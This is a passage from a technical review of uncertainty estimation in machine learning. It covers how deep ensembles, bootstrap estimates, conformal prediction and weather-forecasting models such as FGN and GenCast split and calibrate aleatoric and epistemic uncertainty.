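Suppose each training run is equally likely to produce a member that forecasts 0.1 or one that forecasts 0.9. The forecasts of single members then have a variance of 0.16. The average of $M$ members has a variance of $0.16/M$, which is 0.016 for ensembles of 10 and 0.0016 for ensembles of 100. With unlimited members, every ensemble forecasts 0.5. Huang and colleagues described this averaging effect for training randomness.

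The disagreement is still there, inside each ensemble. Kirsch uses the chain rule for mutual information to separate the two levels:

$$I(y;\text{member}) = I(y;\text{ensemble}) + I(y;\text{member}\mid\text{ensemble}).$$

The left side is the disagreement across all the members. On the right, one term is the disagreement between the ensembles' averages, and the other is the average disagreement within an ensemble. As $M$ grows, the within-ensemble term and the left side both approach the full disagreement that training produces, so the between-ensemble term must go to zero, even though nobody has learned anything about the process.

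Kirsch first tested this on a curve with only four training points, using ten ensembles of between 1 and 64 small networks each. Disagreement between the ensembles fell steadily as the ensembles got larger, even in the gaps between the points. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showed the same effect, so it is not limited to neural networks.

Another test divided 24 image classifiers into equal groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from training, and their disagreement became a slightly less reliable way to distinguish these images from familiar ones. This may be partly because there were fewer groups to compare. The variance between two groups is on average only about half the variance among many groups of the same size. The test on the curve avoids this problem because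 the number of ensembles stays at ten.

Kirsch suspects that one large network may already act as an ensemble, averaging over many internal sub-models. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, making each network 128 times wider reduced the gap in mutual information (the measure of disagreement) between pictures of clothing and digits from 0.188 to 0.100, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement shrank but ranked inputs better, and the score for detecting the clothing pictures rose slightly, from 82.4% to 84.8%.

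Kirsch also extracted ten sub-models from a single wide network by switching off different parts of it. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This is consistent with hidden averaging, but Kirsch says it does not prove that averaging causes the fall in disagreement. The same amount of disagreement can mean different things in a narrow network, a wide one and an average of several, which makes it hard for users to interpret.

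### A robot that explores by following noise

If the labels depend on the available actions, the spread of a single model's predictions should sometimes be a good guide to what is worth finding out. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) provides a test case, in which a robot plans with a world model that predicts compressed representations of future camera images. In one task, the robot must reach a fridge that may be out of view. A deterministic model predicts the fridge in one place, often where it was in the training kitchens. EpicWorldModel turns random noise into a prediction, so different noise samples can put the fridge in different places.

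For each candidate plan, the robot draws ten noise samples and computes the variance $U$ of the predicted futures. It then chooses the plan with the lowest value of

$$\text{distance from goal} - \beta U,$$

where $\beta$ sets the reward for uncertainty. Feng and colleagues call the ten samples an ensemble and their variance "disagreement", but all ten come from one trained model. The two-level procedure described earlier would label this variance aleatoric, and work building on PETS warns against exploring where outcomes are merely random. Here, however, the fridge is already somewhere, like the face-down card, and the robot can turn and look.

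In 60 simulated kitchen runs per method, the deterministic LeWorldModel reached the fridge 45% of the time. EpicWorldModel reached it 72% of the time without the uncertainty reward and 80% with it. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting several possible futures. The reward's effect is clearest in a subset of runs grouped by how much of the fridge was visible at the start.

| Fridge visible at the start | Successes without uncertainty reward | Successes with uncertainty reward |
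|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

One would expect this pattern if the variance reflected a hidden location, but six runs are very few, and Feng and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

An ensemble might not have helped here, because its members could all agree on how often fridges stand on each side, just as Cai and colleagues' networks could agree on an average click rate.

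Feng and colleagues also argue from information theory that the entire spread is information the robot could gain by acting, because the prediction is fixed once the noise sample is known. But knowing the noise also fixes the outcome in any simulator that turns noise into outcomes, including one that simulates coin tosses. The reward works in these tasks because much of what the model cannot predict is hidden in places the camera can reach.

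### Unclear questions

Language models face a similar problem when a user asks "Who won the race?" without saying which race. The uncertainty is irreducible given those words, but the user could remove it with a short reply. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) propose giving this *specification uncertainty* its own term in the decomposition.

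Let $z$ be a possible meaning of the question and $p_z$ the true distribution of answers given that meaning. Let $p$ be the average of these distributions over the possible meanings, and $q$ the model's forecast. With log-loss, the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

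where $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the extra loss from forecasting $b$ when $a$ is true. Each term goes with an action. Asking for clarification reduces specification uncertainty, and improving the model reduces epistemic uncertainty. Neither reduces the residual part, which the system can avoid only by declining to answer.

If the user could equally well mean either of two races with different winners, the specification term is 1 bit and the residual term is zero. If the question is about a future coin toss, the specification term is zero and the residual term is 1 bit. A perfect model gives a 50:50 forecast in both cases. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a record of questions and answers cannot distinguish them either, so they ask another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to write five possible clarifications of each input. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the quality of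 those clarifications.

They tested the terms on 1,000 passages with questions, each in an intact version and a version with the key information removed. Across three ensembles, specification uncertainty scored 77–79% at identifying the versions with missing information, while the best alternative in each case scored 74–78%. Its advantage was larger on a set of ambiguous questions, where it scored 60–67% and no other measure exceeded 55%. The residual term was usually the best of the three terms at predicting wrong answers to clear questions.

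Two earlier methods that also generate clarifications use the opposite labels. They call the uncertainty about meaning aleatoric and the remaining uncertainty epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that the remaining uncertainty can be pure chance, in which case a developer who trusted the epistemic label would try to improve a model that is already perfect.

### The reply from defenders of the split

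Defenders of the two-way split can accept all these examples, because on their account the contradictions come from comparing answers to different questions. Sale, Hüllermeier and two colleagues call the distinction "meaningful and indispensable" in the title of a 2026 reply. As Vashurin and colleagues summarise it, the reply argues that the split depends on the information available in a given setting, such as whether someone can clarify an ambiguous prompt. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* likewise reports the view that the two terms are unambiguous within a fixed model.

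The random walk with an unknown drift supports the reply. The model class is correct, the loss is squared error, and the only way to learn more is to record more steps. Under these conditions, $T$ is noise and $T^2/n$ is ignorance, and the forecaster can use the split to decide how many steps to record.

In the kitchen example, a developer deciding whether to collect more training kitchens should treat the variance in the fridge's position as noise, because more kitchens will not show where this fridge is. The robot's planner should treat the same variance as ignorance, because the robot can turn its camera to look for the fridge. Both labels are correct and useful, but the ten sampled futures are identical in the two cases, so choosing the label requires knowing what the developer or the robot can do.

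## What an ensemble guarantees and how often its spread contains the truth

The disagreement between ensemble members can be too large or too small, even when everyone agrees that it should count as epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have examined its size by proving what it converges to under certain conditions and by counting how often the truth falls inside the intervals it produces.

### A proof for the bootstrap

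In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates study classifiers and use mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. They first show how fast it falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for some input, and let $\sigma_k^2/n$ be the variance of the model's estimate of $p_k$ in large samples. The mutual information is then approximately

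$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Twice as much data leaves half as much epistemic uncertainty.

We can check the formula on the record of wet days. When a forecaster estimates a yes-or-no probability by counting, $\sigma_k^2 = p(1-p)$ for both outcomes, and the formula reduces to $1/(2n)$. For ten recorded days it gives 0.050 nats, while the exact Bayesian calculation for seven rainy days out of ten gives 0.047. Ten observations are enough for the formula to be this accurate because there is only one unknown number.

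Dividing by $p_k$ gives the same error more weight when one outcome is nearly certain. A standard error of one percentage point contributes 0.0002 nats if the true chance is 50%, but 0.005 nats if it is 1%.

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the posterior, which is infeasible to compute for most neural networks, so Jain and Bates use a bootstrap. They give every training example a random weight, refit the model, repeat this many times, and compute the mutual information from the refitted models' forecasts. They prove that the ratio between this estimate and the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The ratio is the right measure because both quantities shrink to zero, so the difference between them would vanish even if the method always returned zero.

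The proof compares the posterior over the model's parameters with the distribution of the refitted parameters. With enough data, the posterior is close to a bell curve whose width depends on how precisely the data determine the parameters. The refitted parameters scatter around the original estimate in a bell curve of the same width. Mutual information depends, to a first approximation, only on the mean and variance of the forecasts, so the two calculations agree.

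The theorem rests on twelve technical assumptions, which in plain words require that:

- the model class contains the true process;
- only one setting of the parameters matches that process, and the data can determine it in every direction;
- forecasts change smoothly with the parameters and never reach exactly 0 or 1;
- the prior does not rule out the true setting;
- training gets very close to the best fit, both on the original data and on each reweighted version;
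- there is a lot of data, although the theorem does not say how much is enough.

Neural networks violate the second assumption because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the forecasts. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for robots and other agents that explore. An agent's bonus for expected information gain fades to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works, even if the environment is noisy. This result also concerns the exact Bayesian quantity, and a deep ensemble is one of several ways to approximate it. An ensemble's disagreement can fade while the ignorance remains, as in Young's hidden coin example.

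### The seed part and the data part

Each refitted network depends on the example weights and the random seed. To separate their effects, Jain and Bates train several networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset. The seed part of the bootstrap estimate is the average disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset. The data part is how much the forecasts differ between datasets after averaging over seeds.

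Suppose two networks trained on one dataset give rain a probability of 0.2 and 0.4, and two trained on another give 0.6 and 0.8. The average predictions for the two datasets are 0.3 and 0.7. The disagreement between these averages is 0.12 bits, which is the data part, and the disagreement within a pair averages 0.03 bits, which is the seed part.

A deep ensemble shows only the seed part, and Jain and Bates measured how much it leaves out on four classification tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. The last column is calculated from the two before it. For CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble captures 0.94 out of a total of 1 + 0.21.

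| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ bootstrap total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| AG News (articles) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

A deep ensemble captures roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap total, which itself leaves out misspecification. It ranked the inputs more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 between its disagreement and the seed part.

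The true shares may be somewhat higher. The average of $B$ networks still contains $1/B$ of the variance due to seeds, and the calculation includes this remainder in the data part. This adds about 0.10 to the first ratio with ten networks per dataset. With the four used for ImageNet, it adds 0.25, which is half the ratio reported there. Subtracting the remainder would change the range of shares to roughly 57–85%.

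A more serious problem is that the networks in the experiments do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that training always reaches a single best fit, in which case the seed has almost no effect. The bootstrap total then consists almost entirely of the data part, and the members of a deep ensemble barely disagree, as in the random walk with an unknown drift. In the experiments, however, the seed part was always larger than the data part. The proof therefore supports the bootstrap for models that satisfy the assumptions, but it does not establish that the bootstrap total is the right target for deep networks, or that a deep ensemble captures most of what the data leave undetermined.

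Jain and Bates suggest that a developer who wants to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger deep ensemble than from more data. A bigger ensemble makes the average forecast depend less on the seeds, but it adds no information about the process being forecast.

### Whether the members are draws from a posterior

If the members were draws from the posterior, their disagreement would estimate the Bayesian quantity without a bootstrap. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) shows that a deep ensemble can count as an approximate Bayesian method under suitable assumptions. Wilson and Izmailov gave an intuitive argument for this in 2020. They reasoned that, with common priors, the posterior puts most of its probability near the weights that fit the data best, and training finds such weights, so the trained members should resemble posterior draws.

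Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved that the resemblance is not exact. They model training as a smooth descent from random starting weights to the bottom of whichever valley in the loss contains the starting point. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of starting weights and $\Theta_i$ the set of starting points from which training ends at the minimum $m_i$. Then

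$$P(\text{member ends at } m_i) = Q_0(\Theta_i).$$

A valley's posterior probability depends on the prior and on how well its models fit the data, but the share of ensemble members that end up there depends on how many starting points lead to it. Suppose the posterior gives one valley 90% and another 10%, and their networks forecast rain with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The posterior variance between models is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.014. If training is equally likely to end in either valley, the variance across a large ensemble is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.040, almost three times as much. With other starting weights, the ensemble's variance could be too small. Ensemble members also sit at the bottom of their valleys, whereas posterior draws scatter around it.

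Wild and colleagues designed two alternatives. One adds noise during training, and the other also makes the members repel one another. Both converge to a well-defined target distribution, unlike an ordinary deep ensemble. But in tests on eight datasets, each of the three methods scored best on two or three, probably because a network's loss has far more valleys than any ensemble has members. In a toy problem with 2,000 valleys and 20 members, 16 members were alone in their valley whichever method was used, so the added noise and repulsion hardly moved them. The theorem shows that an ordinary ensemble's members are not guaranteed to be posterior draws, but it does not show that ordinary ensembles forecast worse.

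In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) regard Wilson and Izmailov's connection as sensible but not rigorous, and prove that a deep ensemble averages over an exact posterior. This seems to contradict Wild and colleagues' conclusion, but the proof uses a prior learned from the data, while Wild and colleagues fix theirs beforehand.

The proof assumes that every member fits the training data as well as any network in the class can. If a prior splits all its probability equally among those members, the posterior equals the prior, because Bayes' rule reweights each member by how well it fits the data, and they all fit equally well. The ensemble's average forecast is then an exact Bayesian average.

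The theorem justifies averaging but doesn't establish whether the members disagree by the right amount. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network also satisfies the theorem, yet it produces no disagreement. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues accept that such priors are arguably too strong and that their result does not identify which prior gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger model with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matches its uncertainty estimates. If that holds generally, the benefit of an ensemble comes mainly from its accuracy.

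### What a few members can show

As the random walk with five members showed, a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance, and this would be true even of perfect posterior draws. If the members' forecasts follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from $M$ members has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

For the four networks in the ImageNet experiment, this is 82%. About one time in seven, the standard deviation across four members would be less than half the true value.

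An interval also misses the truth more often when the ensemble has too few members. Suppose the truth comes from the same bell curve as the members, and a forecaster draws an interval of two estimated standard deviations either side of the members' mean. The interval would contain the truth 95% of the time with unlimited members, but less often with fewer, because its centre and width are both estimates.

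| Members | Relative standard error of the variance | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 83% |
| 5 | 71% | 86% |
| 10 | 47% | 91% |
| 50 | 20% | 95% |

These figures are the best case. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates fast neural substitutes for engineering simulations, warns that one badly trained network can dominate the variance of a small ensemble and that highly correlated members make the variance too small.

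### Ten networks and a crash simulation

Both problems appear in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, July 2026). A conventional simulator takes about 15 minutes per design to compute how a steel bumper beam crumples against a barrier. Chavare varied the thickness of the beam's two parts, ran 90 simulations, and trained networks on 85 of them to predict the outcome directly. The quantity of interest was how far one point on the front of the beam moves at each of 101 moments during the crash.

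This is an unusually clean test of epistemic uncertainty because the simulator has essentially no random noise. The networks could have learned whatever they get wrong, so an ensemble's disagreement should account for the whole error.

Ten networks that differed only in their seeds predicted the five remaining simulations well, with an average error of 2.9%. A band of two standard deviations on either side of their mean should contain the true position about 95% of the time, but Chavare found that it did so 42.2% of the time on average. Having only ten members explains a drop to roughly 90%, but not the rest of the shortfall.

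In two of the five simulations, the band was only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide and contained the truth at 5% and 6% of moments. Nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. In the other three simulations, the band was 10 to 11 millimetres wide and contained the truth at 65–67% of moments. The extra width came from the tenth network, which had trained badly and had an average error of 6.7%, compared with about 2.5% for each of the others.

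Chavare also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and treats the variation between repeated predictions as uncertainty. Its bands averaged 13.8 millimetres and contained the truth at every moment of all five simulations, but its predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 4.5%. Chavare calls these bands well calibrated, but a 95% band that always contains the truth may be too wide. The 101 moments within each crash are also closely related, so the comparison effectively has five test cases rather than 505. All five concern the same point on one beam.

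### Where the intervals did better

Ensembles have come much closer to their stated coverage on other problems, especially when the members also estimate the noise. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) predicts forest biomass between the places that an orbiting laser instrument has measured. Intervals that should have contained 95.4% of the measurements contained 90.5% when each member output a mean and a variance. When the members output only a mean, the intervals reflected only their disagreement and contained 69.8%. Monte Carlo dropout's intervals contained 52.8%, so the method is not generally safer, despite its success in the crash study.

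The comparison also shows how much a learned noise term can contribute to coverage. An interval that leaves out noise should miss many noisy measurements, so the fall to 69.8% does not by itself prove that the models disagreed too little. A network's variance output can also absorb the network's own errors, so the models may have disagreed by the wrong amount even though coverage was 90.5% with the noise term included.

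The same caution applies to *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which tested ensembles of five networks without a noise output on several chemical datasets. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the values contained between 34% and 84%, depending on the dataset. The 84% figure came from a dataset where one training run had much larger errors than the rest, and the paper suggests that this run may have widened the intervals, much as the tenth network did in the crash study.

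Medical imaging provides a more favourable case. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of five-member ensemble that outline organs and other structures in scans and eye photographs. The first was a deep ensemble, in which every member trained on all the data. In the second, each member trained on a different 80%, a split left over from cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. Kirscher and colleagues found that seven of the 14 earlier papers they examined had called the second kind a "deep ensemble".

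The real deep ensembles were better calibrated than the cross-validation ensembles on all three datasets. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.7 percentage points rather than 19.3 on one dataset, 18.3 rather than 19.6 on another and 17.9 rather than 19.9 on the third. They were also slightly better at flagging scans with poor outlines, but the differences were not statistically significant. The cross-validation ensembles matched the disagreement between human experts more closely on two of the datasets.

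The experiment does not isolate the effect of varying the data, because each cross-validation member also learned from fewer examples. Varying the data adds a source of uncertainty that deep ensembles miss, so one might have expected the opposite calibration result. A gap of 17 points is still large.

### Graph networks whose members hardly disagree

Ensembles work well on images, but not always on other data. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested them on graph neural networks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* These networks take data in the form of a graph, such as roads joined at junctions or atoms joined by bonds. They use *message passing*, in which every node repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours.

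On classic image benchmarks, an ensemble assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. In the May 2026 study's main comparison, which covered six datasets, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of about 14%. On a road network in California, an ensemble of five predicted traffic speeds more accurately than a baseline that gave the same forecast everywhere. Yet the ensemble's probabilistic score was much worse (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better) because its forecasts were too confident. A Bayesian version of the network scored 1.32.

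To find out where the gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but removed the disagreement from its variance. On two of the three regression datasets they tested, the score hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from a more accurate average. Calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on the other two. Doubling the ensembles to ten members made almost no difference.

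Averaging the members' weights into one network generally produced a worse network, so the members had not converged to the same weights. Their forecasts were still nearly the same. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which makes the forecasts for neighbouring nodes similar. All members match the known values at the training nodes, so their forecasts can differ only slightly at the nodes in between.

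They turn this into an upper limit on the disagreement. The *energy* of a set of forecasts is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring nodes. Let $\rho$ be the most energy that the members' forecasts have on average, and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ the least energy that any forecast needs to match the training nodes exactly. If all members do match them, the variance between members, summed over all nodes, is at most

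$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how closely the other nodes are connected to the training nodes. For a single node between two training nodes, $\lambda = 2$, so spare energy of 0.5 allows a variance of at most 0.25. For a chain of nine nodes between two training nodes, $\lambda$ is only about 0.1, and the limit on the total rises to about 5.

None of these quantities measures how far the forecasts are from the truth. If traffic speeds change abruptly at an unmeasured junction, smooth forecasts will all miss the change. But the limit does not fully explain the road result, because the Bayesian network also uses message passing and did better.

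### Covering outcomes without knowing the process

A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow can widen them by checking them against new data. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that do this with a mathematical guarantee. In the version called split conformal prediction, the forecaster sets aside $m$ examples that the models have not seen. For each of these calibration examples, the forecaster computes a score such as

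$$s_i = \frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's forecasts. For intervals that should contain 95% of outcomes, the forecaster sorts the scores, takes the one at position $0.95(m+1)$, rounded up, and calls it $q$. The interval for a new case is $\mu \pm q\sigma$.

With 19 calibration examples, $q$ is the largest score. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds $q$ is at most 1 in 20. This bound doesn't require a correct model or a normal distribution.

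Examples must be exchangeable, and the moments within one crash are not exchangeable with those of another, so each simulation would have to count as one example, scored for instance by its worst miss. Chavare's five test simulations would be too few for a 95% guarantee, because using the largest of five scores as the bound guarantees only 5/6, or 83%, coverage.

*Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) applies this method to networks that predict whole functions. It adds a small constant to the ensemble's standard deviation to keep it above zero. The intervals are wider where the members disagree more, but the guarantee does not depend on the disagreement being meaningful. If all members agreed everywhere, every interval would have the same width, and the intervals would still contain the promised share of outcomes on average.

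In practice the guarantee often holds. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) ran learned simulators forward on four physical systems and calibrated their forecast intervals to 90% coverage. On three systems, coverage stayed within 6 percentage points of the target at every forecast horizon. On the fourth, the intervals contained 98–99% of outcomes, although theory allows at most about 91% on average. Coverage on new trajectories from that system was 92% and 89%, which suggests that the original test set differed from the calibration data.

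A forecast interval can contain outcomes at the intended rate even when the ensemble's spread misses the true process. In the earlier random-walk example, the true drift was 0.2 per step, but every member of a deep ensemble estimated it as 0.3. An interval of 0.3 ± 1.96 still contains the next step 94.9% of the time, close to the intended 95%, because the noise in a single step is much larger than the 0.1 error in the drift. A test of one-step forecasts would therefore be unlikely to reveal that error.

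*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that checking how often intervals contain outcomes does not test coverage of the model's parameters or coverage at any particular input. A method's intervals could contain every outcome in easy conditions and only 90% in equally common difficult ones, and still average 95%. In *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026), the 95% intervals from the neural forecaster DeepNPTS contained 66% of outcomes on average. In the worst tenth of the forecast periods, they missed at every step, which a user could not have learned from the average.

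Conformal methods can give separate guarantees for groups that the forecaster identifies in advance. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, considers systems that combine several sensors, any of which may fail. When a sensor fails, new cases no longer resemble the calibration examples, and the ordinary guarantee no longer holds. Calibrating separately for each combination of working sensors gives each combination its own guarantee. Four sensors have 15 such combinations, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration examples for each, or 285 in all. The method cannot calibrate for changes the forecaster has not anticipated, such as a sensor that keeps working but starts to give wrong readings.

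## Weather forecasting: what a calibrated forecast shows about the split

Weather services learn what happened within days of each forecast, so they can check the spread of their forecasts against thousands of outcomes. FGN, Google DeepMind's weather model described in June 2025, samples both models and trajectories, and its total spread is close to the size of its errors. But the total can be right even when the split between noise and ignorance is wrong.

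### How FGN makes a forecast

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* describes the procedure:

1. Train four networks separately, each from its own random starting weights.
2. Give one of them the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart.
3. Draw 32 random numbers from a bell curve and feed them into the network, which outputs the weather six hours later for the whole globe.
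4. Feed that output back in, draw 32 fresh numbers and repeat. Sixty steps make a 15-day trajectory.
5. Produce 14 trajectories from each network, 56 in total.

Each trajectory keeps the same network throughout, because an error in a network's rules would persist from step to step.

FGN uses the same 32 numbers for every place on Earth, while each step outputs about 87 million values, so one draw has to change the weather in many places together. If every location had its own noise, each local temperature could be plausible while the map contained no recognisable storm. The researchers suspect that this restriction is why FGN produces realistic maps, even though its training scores each location separately.

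Drawing the 32 numbers is mathematically equivalent to slightly changing the network's weights, so FGN represents both kinds of uncertainty by varying the network. Training adjusts the effect of the 32 numbers until the spread fits the data, but how much the four networks differ depends on their random seeds and is not adjusted.

The paper calls the noise aleatoric "from the perspective of a model" because the weather data do not capture the full state of the atmosphere. It attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited data and imperfect training. It describes using the four networks as an informal approximation to Bayesian inference.

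### Accuracy, spread and the comparison with GenCast

FGN trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is also the main measure of its accuracy. For a forecast distribution and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread.

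Suppose one forecast always gives 20 degrees and another gives 18 or 22 with equal probability. If the outcome is 20, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the outcome is 25, the first scores 5 and the second scores 4. Spread worsens the score when the central forecast is right and improves it when the central forecast is far off, so the best average score comes from the right amount of spread. During training, FGN estimates the score from just two draws.

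The *spread-skill ratio* measures the amount of spread directly. Let $S^2$ be the average variance of $N$ trajectories and $E^2$ the average squared error of their mean. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, gives the ratio as

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{E^2 - S^2/N}}.$$

If the real weather behaves like one more trajectory, drawn from a distribution with variance $v$, the squared error of the mean is $v + v/N$ on average. Subtracting $S^2/N$ leaves $v$, so the ratio is 1. The forecasts are overconfident if the ratio is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. With 56 trajectories, the subtraction changes the ratio by about 1%.

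DeepMind compared FGN with its earlier model GenCast, which has one network. GenCast starts each 12-hour step from random noise and gradually refines it into a weather map, so all of its spread comes from sampling that network. The comparison used 56 trajectories from each system and covered 2023. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, where a target is a combination of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The average improvement was 6.5%. FGN's spread-skill ratio was very close to 1 at all lead times. GenCast's was slightly worse over the first five to seven days but still good.

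Much of this improvement did not require an ensemble, as the paper's tests of simpler versions show.

| Version of FGN | Networks | Time step | Targets at least as good as GenCast | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size, trained on single steps | 1 | 12 hours | 91% | 2.7% |
| GenCast's size, also trained on sequences of up to 8 steps | 1 | 12 hours | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Full system, each network about 3 times larger | 4 | 6 hours | 99.9% | 6.5% |

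The last row adds larger networks, a shorter time step and the ensemble together, so we can't tell how much of the final 2.5 percentage points comes from the ensemble.

Cheon's Sonny-ENS, from November 2026, gives a cleaner comparison. It uses much less compute, with three networks that each produce 17 trajectories. Using one network instead of three made the CRPS only 0.8% worse, while using a smaller network made it 5.2% worse. But the three networks began as copies of one trained network and were trained separately only in the last stage, so they had little opportunity to diverge. Four networks trained separately from the start might contribute more.

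The FGN researchers also had to replace one member of their ensemble because its seed produced several unstable trajectories during validation. They noticed the problem in the forecasts' average pattern of large and small features, and retrained the network with another seed. This was sensible, since a single bad network can widen the spread for the wrong reason, as the tenth network did in the crash study. But it also means that the researchers partly selected the final four networks instead of taking whatever random training produced.

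### How the right total can hide the wrong parts

The random walk with an unknown drift shows why a ratio of 1 cannot validate the split. With 100 recorded steps, the correct variance after $T$ steps is $T + T^2/100$, where the first term is noise and the second is ignorance. Now take a single model that knows nothing about its own ignorance but adds too much noise, with a variance at step $t$ of

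$$1 + \frac{2t-1}{100}.$$

Summed over $T$ steps, this is also $T + T^2/100$. The model's spread-skill ratio is 1 at every lead time, and any number of identical copies of it would show no disagreement. Someone who trusted the split would conclude that recording more steps is pointless, even though 300 more steps would reduce the variance at $T = 100$ from 200 to 125.

Checking many lead times rules out cruder errors. A model with a constant noise variance of 2 would also have the correct total variance of 200 at $T = 100$, but at $T = 10$ its variance would be 20 instead of 11, making its standard deviation 1.35 times the correct value. A model can match the total at every lead time only if its noise variance grows with lead time, which a network could learn if its input made clear how far ahead it was forecasting.

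A small amount of disagreement between models is also hard to detect in the ratio. If disagreement makes up 10% of a calibrated forecast's variance, removing all of it lowers the ratio only from 1 to $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. Evaluations of the same system can differ by more than that. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) reports ratios of 0.89–0.97 for FGN, which uses four models and had slightly too little spread for its errors, and 1.03–1.24 for GenCast, a single sampled model that had too much.

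A model doesn't need to produce a spread for its forecasts to be calibrated. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) tested rainfall forecasts over Africa from several models, including GraphCast, which gives one forecast with no randomness. They used past forecasts and outcomes to convert each model's output into a calibrated distribution. After this conversion, GraphCast's overall accuracy was comparable to FGN's, although FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. GraphCast's distributions came entirely from its past errors, so they did not show which errors were noise and which were ignorance.

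A forecast can also have the right spread at each location but the wrong correlations between locations. Suppose a forecast has a variance of 1 at each of 100 locations. The variance of the average is 0.01 if the errors are independent and 1 if every location has the same error. The ratio at individual locations is the same in both cases.

*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) randomly changed the weights of models that give only one forecast, so that each model could produce many trajectories. The spread stayed calibrated at individual grid points, but at ten days the ratios for averages over large areas were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.6 for three of the four models. Each trajectory had a nearly constant offset, which local noise would not produce. Area averages can therefore show whether errors persist across space, much as long forecasts show whether they persist over time.

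The atmosphere amplifies small differences whatever their source, which makes it harder to trace where a forecast's uncertainty came from. Cheon measured this in one Sonny-ENS network, whose only randomness comes from dropout. Dropout introduced 3.8 times as much variance near the equator as at latitudes above 45°. Over the next three days, however, the spread in a standard measure of air pressure aloft grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50° north and only 1.5 at the equator. The spread was therefore widest where the atmosphere is unstable rather than where the network had introduced the most uncertainty.

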